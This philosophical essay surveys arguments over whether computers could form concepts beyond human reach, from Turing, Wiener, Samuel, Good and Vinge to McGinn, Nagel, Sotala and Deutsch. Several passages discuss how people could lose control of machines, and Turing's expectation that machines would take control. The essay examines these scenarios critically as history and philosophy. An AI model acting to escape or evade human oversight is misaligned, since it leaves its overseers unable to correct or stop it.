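# Whether powerful computers could develop concepts and reasoning beyond human capacity

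## The claim and where it comes from

Since the first electronic computers, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have asked whether a machine with enough processing power could develop ways of thinking that no person could follow. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation, but it also matters in practice because people control a machine by understanding, at least roughly, what it is doing. If a computer or a network of computers reasoned with ideas that no human mind could hold, the people responsible for it might be unable to tell a sound decision from a disastrous one. Some writers go further and hold that people should not interfere with such a machine at all.

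Much of the disagreement is about what "beyond" means. A pocket calculator already uncontroversially exceeds human capacity in one sense, but stronger versions of the claim require much more to be true.

### Terms

A concept is a reusable way of grouping things that lets a mind or program recognise, predict or infer something about them. "Mammal" is a concept, and someone who knows that a whale is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and suckles its young. A principle of reasoning is a general rule or method for drawing conclusions or choosing plans, such as testing a claim by supposing it false and looking for a contradiction.

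Processing power is the number of elementary operations that a computer, or a network of computers, can carry out in a given time. It measures only the amount of computation, so one machine may run a payroll while another with the same processing power searches for mathematical proofs.

Human oversight is people's ability to learn what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Any one of these abilities can fail while the others remain. An operator has lost oversight if they can switch the machine off but don't know what it is doing, or if they can see everything it does but can't stop it.

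### Three readings of "exceeding human capacity"

On the weakest reading of the claim, a machine does the same thinking as a person, only faster or in greater volume. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method requires 10,000 products of single digits. At one a second, a person would need nearly three hours to work them out, and would then have to add them up. A computer using the same method finishes in a tiny fraction of a second, but the person could have reached the same answer.

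On a stronger reading, machines will arrive at concepts that no human has yet had but that a human could learn with teaching and time. A geometry proof shows what such a concept might look like. The usual proofs that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles add extra lines to the figure. Good (1962), a British statistician writing about what the computer programs of his day had produced, cited a proof that needs none. It compares a triangle AOB, in which OA equals OB, with the triangle BOA, which is the same triangle read in the other direction. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between the two sides is the same in both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Geometers had known this proof since antiquity, so it is not a new concept. But many capable people never think of treating one triangle as two, and anyone who hears the idea can follow it within a minute.

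The strongest reading concerns unlearnable concepts, which no human could acquire whatever the teaching, time or tools. They can only be illustrated by analogy, because any concept a reader could grasp from an example would be learnable. A dog can learn that the rattle of keys means a walk, but no training will teach it what a mortgage is. On this reading, some concepts are beyond people in the same way, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure.

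The line between learnable and unlearnable concepts is not always sharp. A concept that takes three hundred years of study is learnable in principle, but no one could learn it in a lifetime unless better teaching or tools reduced the time needed.

The three readings also need different evidence. Nobody disputes the first, and one well-documented case would establish the second. The third can't be established as directly, because even if everyone who has tried to learn something has failed, a later attempt might succeed.

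### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguished three forms of it. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work, describes one form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. This description matches the first reading almost word for word. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system.

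Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, summarise the definition of a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves as more members join or as they organise themselves better. It covers the volume half of the first reading, but it can also cover part of the second. Human science is a collective of ordinary minds, and it has steadily produced concepts that none of its members had at the start.

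The second and third readings fit most naturally with the idea of quality superintelligence, which is compatible with either. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. According to the guide to Bostrom's chapter, such a system can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot carry out in practice. A task may be out of reach in practice because no one has yet found the right concept, because learning it would take too long, or because no human could ever learn it, and only the last reason amounts to the strong claim.

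*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion thread on Bostrom's book, contains the objection that a quality superintelligence would seem to be nothing more than a very fast human. The objection builds on Bostrom's concession, in a note, that people can carry out any computation very slowly, because they can follow by hand the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. A person who performed one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than thirty years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs a billion. They would reach the right output, but might understand what the program was working out no better than a clerk understands a text he copies in a language he cannot read. The point in dispute is whether the equivalence between person and machine extends from answers to concepts.

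A network of computers most directly offers the collective form. Connecting more machines adds members and speeds up work that can be divided among them. In a search for the factors of a very large number, for example, each machine can try its own share of the candidates. But a thousand extra machines would do little to speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous result.

Whether a network also offers quality is much less clear. Bostrom himself argued that human achievements owe a great deal to the architecture of the individual brain, citing the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which had no giant society to draw on. If he is right, joining many minds of one kind does not by itself produce a better kind of mind. The evidence is not decisive, since even an isolated band inherits techniques from earlier generations. Still, the step from more processing power to new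 kinds of thought needs a separate argument, which the early history of the idea mostly lacks.

### Turing in 1951

The mathematician Alan Turing put the prospect to a general audience in two radio talks. The first, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was for The '51 Society, a BBC Home Service discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing thought it probable that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

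Turing's idea of machines that improve by talking to each other is an early sketch of the network version of the claim. He based the claim on the machines' speed, endurance and exchange with each other, which are speed and collective advantages. He did not assert that the machines would hold ideas no person could learn.

The BBC broadcast his other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), on 15 May of that year. In it, he argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does. His reasoning depends on a digital computer's ability to imitate a very wide class of other machines, given enough storage and speed. Processing power therefore already has a large role in the argument, but as a requirement for imitating a brain, not as a means of surpassing one.

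### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, made the first sustained argument about control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the comforting popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain subject to its makers.

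1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act faster and more precisely than people.
2. A machine that learns from the record of its past results changes its own policy, so its designers lose sight of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.
3. People may be able to work out those stages sooner or later, but nothing guarantees that they can do so while the machine is still running.
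4. To stop a machine in time, people must know that it needs stopping.
5. People can therefore lose effective control of a machine that they built, that they could in principle understand, and that they have the physical means to switch off.

His main example for the second step was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine, he explained, gives a numerical weight to factors such as pieces gained, command of the board and mobility, and then chooses the move with the greatest total. In the linear case the score of a move is

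score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each *f* is a factor and each *w* its weight. With fixed weights the machine plays rigidly, and an opponent can use the same trick against it again and again. A learning machine stops from time to time to find the weights that correspond best to won games as against lost ones, and then plays on with those. According to Wiener such machines came to beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, although they remained clumsy in the endgame, because most of them followed one strategy through all stages of the game.

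Wiener illustrated the fourth step with an example from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Wiener thought that the operators of a fast machine could similarly be able to act but lack the information to know that they should. In his everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his military example, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the games' rules for victory do not match what the country really wants. He concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire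 and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener granted that people may never be able to build a machine whose behaviour they could not comprehend sooner or later, but added that "later" might mean generations. The danger he described arises even if people understand the machine soon, and it grows if understanding takes generations. His argument therefore needs only a modest claim about concepts, since it does not require any that people could never learn.

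Arthur Samuel of IBM, who knew the main example well because he had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him reaffirming the statement Wiener had set out to reject: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in." The extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his reasoning.

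1. A machine has no will and does not work by magic.
2. The intentions that it seems to show are either those of the programmer or subsidiary ones, which the machine derives from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules.
3. Malfunctions aside, then, nothing comes out that people have not put in, and the machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

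The two men relied on different senses of "put in". For Samuel, a result counts as put in if it follows from rules that a person wrote down. A learning program's results do follow from such rules, but only in the way that theorems of geometry follow from axioms, and someone can write the axioms without knowing the theorems. Wiener assumed that what matters for control is what people know at the time. Samuel's own results support Wiener on this point. In the abstract of his paper on the checkers experiments, Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play a better game than the person who wrote it. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of parameters whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". It arrived at the final weights through play, without a person supplying them.

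Samuel's position still has some force. He supplied the factors on the list, and the program's achievement was to weigh them well. It found better values for concepts that a human had supplied, which is far from finding a new concept, let alone an unlearnable one. Wiener conceded this when he called the repertory of factors rigid, though he considered the weighting itself original. Samuel was also right that the checkers program has no will, but Wiener's argument does not require one. The bottle factory causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of free will also left out the possibility that an ordinary mechanical process can produce results that the person who started it did not foresee and cannot catch in time.

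Neither man changed his mind much. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In a reviewer's comment on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. He granted that computers' handling of information had far exceeded what Wiener expected, and he estimated that computers were a million times faster than the brain. In one version of the comment, he supposed that Wiener would have been more alarmed had he foreseen these developments. Samuel's judgement does little to test Wiener's argument, because it covers two decades in which few machines had either the speed or the scope of action that the argument assumes.

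Wiener and Samuel were closer on the source of the danger than their exchange suggests, since both blamed people. In his comments, Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 paper, which described the risk from machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he thought this still held. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as essentially intellectual laziness. The two men differed over whether people would notice their mistakes soon enough to correct them.

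### Good's docile machine and Vinge's waking network

Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, argued that superior machines would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which dates from 1965, opens by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

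Good attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A book excerpt on Bookmate preserves this important condition, but organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, ends the passage one clause early and omits it. Wiener had already questioned whether such a condition could be met. He compared intelligent machines to slaves whom a master wants to be both clever and obedient, and observed that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Good's hope also assumes that people could learn the concepts behind the method of control, since otherwise even a perfectly docile machine could not explain it to them.

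Good also did not explain how machines would come up with new ideas. He considered machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but humans more imaginative. His definition covers all intellectual activities, including forming concepts, so the explosion begins only once a machine matches human imagination.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, explicitly extended the claim to computer networks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted the imminent creation of entities with greater than human intelligence and listed four ways this might happen. Single computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Links between people and computers might become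 so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge held that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and he forecast greater than human intelligence within thirty years based on hardware's steady progress. That progress is in processing power, and to get from there to superhuman thought, he added that if people can build a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones will follow shortly. His phrase "wake up", which he kept in quotation marks, describes an outcome but not how it would happen. The network he thought might wake up also includes its users. The humans would then be part of the superior intellect, so it is not obvious which of its concepts would be beyond them or anyone else.

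### Oversight and deference

People who argue that machines could develop superhuman concepts often also claim that humans could not oversee such machines. Wiener's example of the factory owner shows that oversight can fail even without superhuman concepts, because information arrives too late. Oversight might also succeed when a machine does have such concepts, since people might be able to check its answers, limit what it can act on or switch it off without sharing those concepts. An argument that oversight is impossible therefore has to rest on facts about timing, information and checking, not just on how strange the machine's ideas are.

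The other claim is that people should defer to such systems rather than oversee them, accepting the machine's judgement over their own because they think it more reliable. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so no fact about what concepts a machine can develop settles it. Someone who makes it has to show that the machine is more reliable on the matter in hand, that people have good grounds for thinking so, and that it serves purposes they accept. Neither Wiener nor Good drew this conclusion. Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, and Good wanted the machine to explain how people could stay in control.

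## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

No one can give an example of a concept that humans cannot learn, so philosophers who think such concepts exist argue for them indirectly, from the nature of minds and from a comparison between humans and animals. The argument has five steps.

1. Every mind that evolution has produced has limits on the concepts it can form.
2. Such limits can put truths wholly out of reach. No amount of teaching will give a chimpanzee quantum mechanics.
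3. Human minds are also products of evolution.
4. So some truths are closed to human minds.
5. A mind with a different makeup might be able to reach them.

The conclusion about humans does not follow from the earlier steps alone, because a mind's limits can make some truths slow or difficult to reach without excluding any. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that human limits resemble a chimpanzee's closely enough to exclude some truths.

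### What counts as closure

The usual definition of this idea comes from the British philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P or an understanding of T. Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and people may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot, such as being an electron. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible parts, whether or not a given creature can form any idea of them.

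Much human ignorance is not cognitive closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, spelled out three conditions that McGinn had left implicit. First, the obstacle must lie in the knower's mind. The inability of people on Earth to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because an alien with far better faculties would face the same limit. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out whatever people will never discover for lack of time, interest or money. Third, it must be complete, so that people cannot produce a true theory of the thing at all.

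The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people have not yet solved but could, from mysteries, which the human mind is not equipped to solve. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) added that a mystery is always a mystery for some organism. People may understand something that baffles a rat, and an ant may do by instinct something that baffles people.

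In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that constraints arising within the mind restrict the kinds of problems people can solve, and hence the kinds of things they can know. An inborn constraint need not close off any thoughts, however, as an example Fodor discussed for another purpose shows. The psychologist George Miller found that people who hear a list of nonsense syllables once can repeat about seven of them. This suggests that some mechanism in the head has a fixed capacity, but people can get around it by writing the syllables down.

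### Whether every evolved mind has limits

Chomsky considers this premise a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. For an organism to grow into anything in particular, its genes must direct its growth along some paths and so exclude others. The genes that give people arms, legs and a mammal's visual system also prevent them from growing wings or seeing as insects do. An organism without such constraints would be shapeless, moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. Chomsky expects the same of minds, which could not grasp anything without constraints that also put some thoughts out of reach.

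The premise is hard to reject in this form, but it concerns what a mind can do by nature. People cannot navigate as ants and bees do, but Chomsky notes that they can sometimes duplicate those feats with sophisticated instruments. A thought is closed to human minds only if people cannot reach it by indirect means either.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that the search for better explanations makes human progress unbounded, a view related to the claim that human minds are universal. Chomsky answers that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the infinite set of integers leaves out the real numbers that fill the line between them. An English speaker can usually say what a Greek sentence says, so excluding Greek sentences barely limits what English can express. The real numbers are a stronger example for Chomsky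 because they outnumber the integers, so no scheme can label every real number with a different integer. His examples don't show which of these cases human thought resembles.

Fodor believed in limits for a related reason. He thought something inborn must constrain which concepts a mind can acquire. Critics reply that people also acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. A patient can ask sensible questions about her thyroid hormones although she could not identify one in a laboratory. But someone has to form a concept before others can borrow it this way. A person could even borrow a concept from a machine in this thin sense, by repeating the machine's word for something without being able to say what the word refers to. Instruments weaken Fodor's case more, since a Geiger counter lets people detect radiation that none of them can sense.

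### The comparison with animals

Chomsky's favourite example is a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers. He writes that rats cannot solve it, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment, though the claim is easy to believe. McGinn adds the example of armadillos, which cannot do elementary arithmetic.

These cases make it seem arbitrary to suppose that the series of ever more capable minds stops at the point where everything becomes knowable. McGinn asks how it would have sounded to claim that Cro-Magnons could know everything. But his example works against him, because Cro-Magnons were biologically modern humans, and a Cro-Magnon child who grew up today could probably learn physics as well as anyone else. An observer 30,000 years ago might have mistaken their ignorance for a limit of their minds when they lacked only teachers and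 books.

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher and one of McGinn's critics, replied that the comparison fails because people understand the questions that McGinn says they cannot answer. McGinn himself states those questions at length. A chimpanzee cannot understand a question about electrons, so electrons do not puzzle it.

McGinn's 1989 paper already gave an example of a mind that could understand a question but never reach the answer. He described a mind built as the philosopher David Hume supposed human minds to be, in which every idea is a copy of something the senses have presented. Such a mind could see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the explanation because it could not form the idea of an unobservable atom. McGinn suspects that human children are often in this position for a while.

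Dennett nevertheless thought that the ability to state a problem matters, because it lets a creature propose answers, test them and discard the ones that fail. Without that ability, the creature cannot start. McGinn's imaginary mind shows only that this process can fail.

Dennett's reply also does not address questions that people cannot ask. If some truths are as far beyond people as electrons are beyond chimpanzees, people are not puzzled by them, and no list of famous unsolved problems includes them. The comparison with animals supports the existence of such truths better than it supports McGinn's own examples. But those who believe in such truths cannot point to a particular one, because human inquiry would contain no sign of it.

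### Consciousness as a test case

McGinn's main example is the question of how a brain gives rise to conscious experience. He admitted that a long history of failure to answer it is suggestive but hardly conclusive, and tried to show why people must fail.

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains why it is conscious.
2. People learn about consciousness by introspection. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but not with how those experiences depend on the brain, so it cannot reveal P.
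3. People learn about the brain through their senses, which present things laid out in space. No spatial property seems able to explain an experience.
4. Inference from what people perceive will not reach P either. They infer hidden things in order to explain what they have observed, and the observed workings of a brain call only for physical explanations.
5. So people have no way of forming the concept of P.

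Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding: representational, which means having an accurate and connected account of something, and psychological, which means feeling that a theory makes sense. A person can have both, either one alone, or neither. In their view, McGinn offers evidence that people feel baffled, but concludes that they cannot form a true theory.

| Can people produce the true theory? | What do they grasp intuitively? | Example |
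|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth's motion round the Sun |
| Yes | No true theory | Perhaps quantum superposition |
| No | A false theory | Existing accounts of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No true theory, even if someone handed it to them | The true account of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Quantum superposition is the idea that a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe how such particles behave. If the theory is correct, they have access to the truth without feeling that they grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry think the true theory of consciousness could turn out the same way, and McGinn overlooks this possibility.

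Their accusation fits part of McGinn's argument well. To show that perception cannot reveal P, he asks readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. This tests what people find satisfying. The accusation fits the step about inference less well, because there McGinn makes a claim about which concepts people can introduce, regardless of how they feel about them. But that step has a different weakness, because scientists who study consciousness also ask people what they are experiencing. A theory that explained both these reports and the brain activity might need concepts that neither would require by itself.

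Chomsky thinks science loses something when it settles for a theory whose account of the world no one can grasp. Galileo and his contemporaries counted a phenomenon as understood only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and Newton himself called such action "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. His theory worked anyway, and later physicists stopped worrying about the problem. Chomsky sees this as science giving up on making the world intelligible and settling for intelligible theories about it. Vlerick and Boudry would count Newton's theory as a plain success, because it gives us representational access.

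Both descriptions fit the history. Which one matters depends on what people want from understanding. An engineer can predict a satellite's path even if gravity remains inconceivable in Galileo's sense, but that inconceivability may be a serious loss to a philosopher who wants to see why masses attract one another. A true theory that people can state and use is not closed to them in McGinn's sense, however strange it seems. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have rebutted only McGinn's argument and do not claim that the human mind is open to everything.

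### Davidson's objection and Nagel's answer

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that the idea of a concept beyond human reach is coherent. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that truth is relative to a conceptual scheme, a set of concepts that organizes raw experience and makes it intelligible.

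1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language. Two speakers have different schemes only if their languages resist translation into each other.
2. Suppose that translation fails completely. Something else must then show that the foreign sounds or marks are a language at all. Two candidates are that the language organises the world or experience, and that it fits the evidence.
3. Only a collection of distinct things can be organised. One can tidy a wardrobe by arranging the clothes, but an empty wardrobe offers nothing to arrange. Anyone who says which things a foreign language organises has already picked them out in familiar terms, and has begun to translate.
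4. A language that fits all the evidence is just a language whose sentences are largely true.
5. People have no grip on truth in a foreign language apart from translation. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the end of that statement translates its beginning.
6. So no one can make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.
7. If translation fails only in part, translators must still assume that the foreign speakers are right about most things, or they could not begin. When a sentence then resists them, they can blame a difference in beliefs or a difference in concepts, and nothing settles which.

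Davidson concluded that neither complete nor partial failure of translation makes sense of the idea of different conceptual schemes (Wrisley, 2011, *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*). It follows, according to the entry on Davidson in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody could judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. By this argument, if people could translate nothing of what went on inside a machine, they would have no grounds for saying it had concepts at all.

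One reply to Davidson is that a belief can be true even if people have no grounds for it. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests that Davidson confuses whether a community speaks a language with whether people have reason to believe it does. A community's speech might express thoughts that no outsider could ever recognise as thoughts.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a fuller answer in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He regarded Davidson's position as a form of idealism, the view that what exists depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel was attacking: necessarily, if something exists, then someone who counts as "one of us" could exist and conceive of it. Roughly, "us" means anyone with mental capacities not much above or below Nagel's own. Edward observes that Nagel excludes people who permanently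 have a mental age of nine, the subjects of his thought experiment.

Such people, Nagel supposed, could never understand the general theory of relativity or Gödel's theorem, a famous result about the limits of formal proof. He then imagined a species for whom this condition is normal, with a language that other humans could translate into part of their own. If no other humans existed, relativity would hold just as before, but no one could conceive of it. A member of this species who guessed that the world contained things none of them could ever understand would be right, even if a companion dismissed the guess as meaningless because no one could say what those things were. Nagel thought that human beings might well be in the same position.

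The example works because translation fails in only one direction. An ordinary adult can express everything the permanent nine-year-olds say, but the nine-year-olds cannot express everything the adult says. The part they understand gives them good reason to believe the adult has a language, and the adult's success in building things they cannot build gives them reason to think the rest of the language means something. Davidson's reasoning is strongest against a mind that shares nothing with people. A machine that could discuss the weather in English but also used concepts no person could follow would be a much harder case for him.

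Nagel stipulated, though, that his imaginary people can never learn relativity. Because the example assumes closure, it can show that the idea makes sense but not that any thoughts are closed to humans.

### Concepts as tools for prediction

We can ask what difference having a closed concept would make even if we cannot say what the concept is about. In *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, Sotala (2015) used a model by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors in which a concept is a region in a space of qualities. Colours, for example, vary in hue, intensity and brightness, and "blue" is a region of the space with those three dimensions. In this model, much of the work of learning a concept is acquiring a new dimension. Dividing that dimension to match the examples is then comparatively simple.

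Until about age five, for example, children have no separate dimension for the volume of a liquid and confuse it with the liquid's height in the container. If someone pours juice from a wide glass into a narrow one, a child who judges by height will expect there to be more juice. The child sees the glasses as well as an adult does but lacks the dimension of volume, which would correct the prediction.

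Sotala supposed that an AI might start with human concepts and then give itself new senses or new kinds of thought, and so acquire dimensions that people lack. He compared this to life on a flat plane where a rectangle marks a forbidden area. An inhabitant who discovers height has to ask whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or whether he may pass over them. The original rule doesn't cover this, because its author had no idea of height. Similarly, the invention of the aeroplane made it unclear whether landowners could forbid flights over their land, until courts and legislatures limited ownership to a certain height.

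This difficulty can arise even when the relevant concept is not closed to human minds, as it did with the aeroplane. Everyone knew about height before 1903, but lawyers had never needed it to decide who owned a field. A rule can fail in the same way whenever a machine uses a dimension that its supervisors have not thought of, even one they could learn in an afternoon.

Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2019), the series the essay belongs to, treats concepts as tools for achieving values, and minds use them partly to predict what will happen. In these terms, a concept would be closed to people only if it improved predictions and no person could ever learn to use it, even with instruments and equations. This condition is hard to meet, because people already use dimensions they cannot perceive or picture. They read the direction of a magnetic field from a compass, and they represent a point in ten-dimensional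 space as a list of ten numbers.

A harder case would be a useful concept that depended on how a million measurements interact. A patient person could follow the rule by hand and make the correct prediction, but might not be able to recognise a new instance without repeating the whole calculation, or notice when the rule had stopped working. They could use the concept to make predictions but not to infer anything further, so it would be misleading to say either that they had fully acquired it or that they had not acquired it at all.

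### What a different mind would need

If some truths are closed to people, whether a machine could reach them depends on why people cannot. McGinn called a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He thought most closed problems were only relatively closed. He was undecided about the problem of consciousness, but wrote that he would not be surprised if it were absolutely closed.

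He also argued that greater intelligence would not be enough. However large the frontal lobes of humanity's descendants become, they will not solve the problem of consciousness if they still form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. By the same reasoning, a machine that formed concepts as people do, but a million times faster, could not grasp anything that this way of forming concepts excludes. It would have to form concepts differently. McGinn could just about imagine a mind that thought of brains and experiences in the way people think of numbers, without drawing on the senses or introspection, but he had no account of how such a mind would work.

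Chomsky allows that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people cannot solve them. His reasoning about scope and limits would apply to that intelligence too, if its design shapes its abilities as genes shape an animal's. The same structure that let it understand some truths would prevent it from understanding others, possibly including some that any person understands. McGinn's views suggest an example. He held that a mind can conceive only of the kinds of experience it has itself, so a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red. If he is right, a machine with no experiences could not grasp it either.

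A truth can also be closed to human minds without being of much use. On McGinn's account, people will never conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat, yet zoologists can measure a bat's calls, explain how it uses the echoes to catch a moth, and predict its flight. Anyone who claims that closed concepts would give a machine power over people has to identify something the machine could do with those concepts that people could not match, or even check, by other means.

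## The argument that people can learn any concept

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argued that people can understand anything that any mind can explain, and that machines could outdo them only in speed and memory. His argument starts from a discovery about computers.

### The universal machine

In the 1930s Turing set out to say exactly what a person does when calculating by rule, without judgement or insight. He imagined a machine with a long tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules fixes what it writes there and which way it moves next. For example, three rules are enough to add one to a binary number, starting from the rightmost digit:

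- If the square holds 1, write 0 and move left.
- If the square holds 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1. That leaves 1100, which is twelve.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that machines of this kind can carry out every calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that very different definitions of computability turned out to pick out the same functions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recounts how Church and his colleague Stephen Kleene listed conditions that computable functions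 should satisfy, without mentioning machines, and arrived at exactly the functions that Turing's machines compute.

Turing also found that one machine can do the work of all the others. A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. This universal machine reads another machine's table, looks up the rule that applies, and makes the change the other machine would have made. Ordinary computers are universal until they run out of memory, which is why the same laptop can edit photographs and forecast the weather.

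Deutsch extends the thesis from calculations to physical objects. He holds that a universal computer could imitate any of them, including a brain. In *The Deutsch Files III*, he told the podcaster Naval (2024) that he had proved this, assuming quantum theory is true. In another interview with Naval, he concluded that the computers of visitors from Alpha Centauri might be faster than ours and have more memory, but could not compute anything that ours cannot.

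### Deutsch's argument

In the passage from his book, Deutsch is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The discussion thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the passage, and Deutsch explained his reasoning again in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The argument below draws on both sources.

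1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of any program, so people are universal in the same sense.
3. Any other mind, whether alien or artificial, is also a program running on physical hardware. A person could therefore carry out whatever computation it carries out.
4. The remaining differences in hardware are differences of speed and memory, and people can make these up with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
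5. Explanations are computable, because a mind that creates or understands one does so by running a program.
6. Someone might still claim that people would fail to understand certain explanations, however much speed and memory they had. Deutsch answers that this amounts to calling the world inexplicable, and that a realm only superhumans can explain is no better supported than the gods of Greek myth.
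7. So people are "universal explainers", and machines can surpass them only in speed and memory.

Deutsch told Patel that half of the argument is about hardware and half about software. Turing's work supports the hardware half, but there is much less support for the software half. In the book, Deutsch says he is guessing that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and that he assumes only tentatively that humans' various mental abilities arrived together in one jump. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is.

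The comparison with myth does not fill the gap in the argument. Rees suggested that human brains might not be able to hold the explanation for some parts of the world, not that those parts have no explanation. If a chimpanzee's failure to learn quantum theory has a natural cause, a human failure could have one too. Deutsch fairly complains that anyone could offer "beyond human understanding" as an excuse for any unsolved problem. That is a reason to distrust the excuse in a particular case, but not to think it could never be true.

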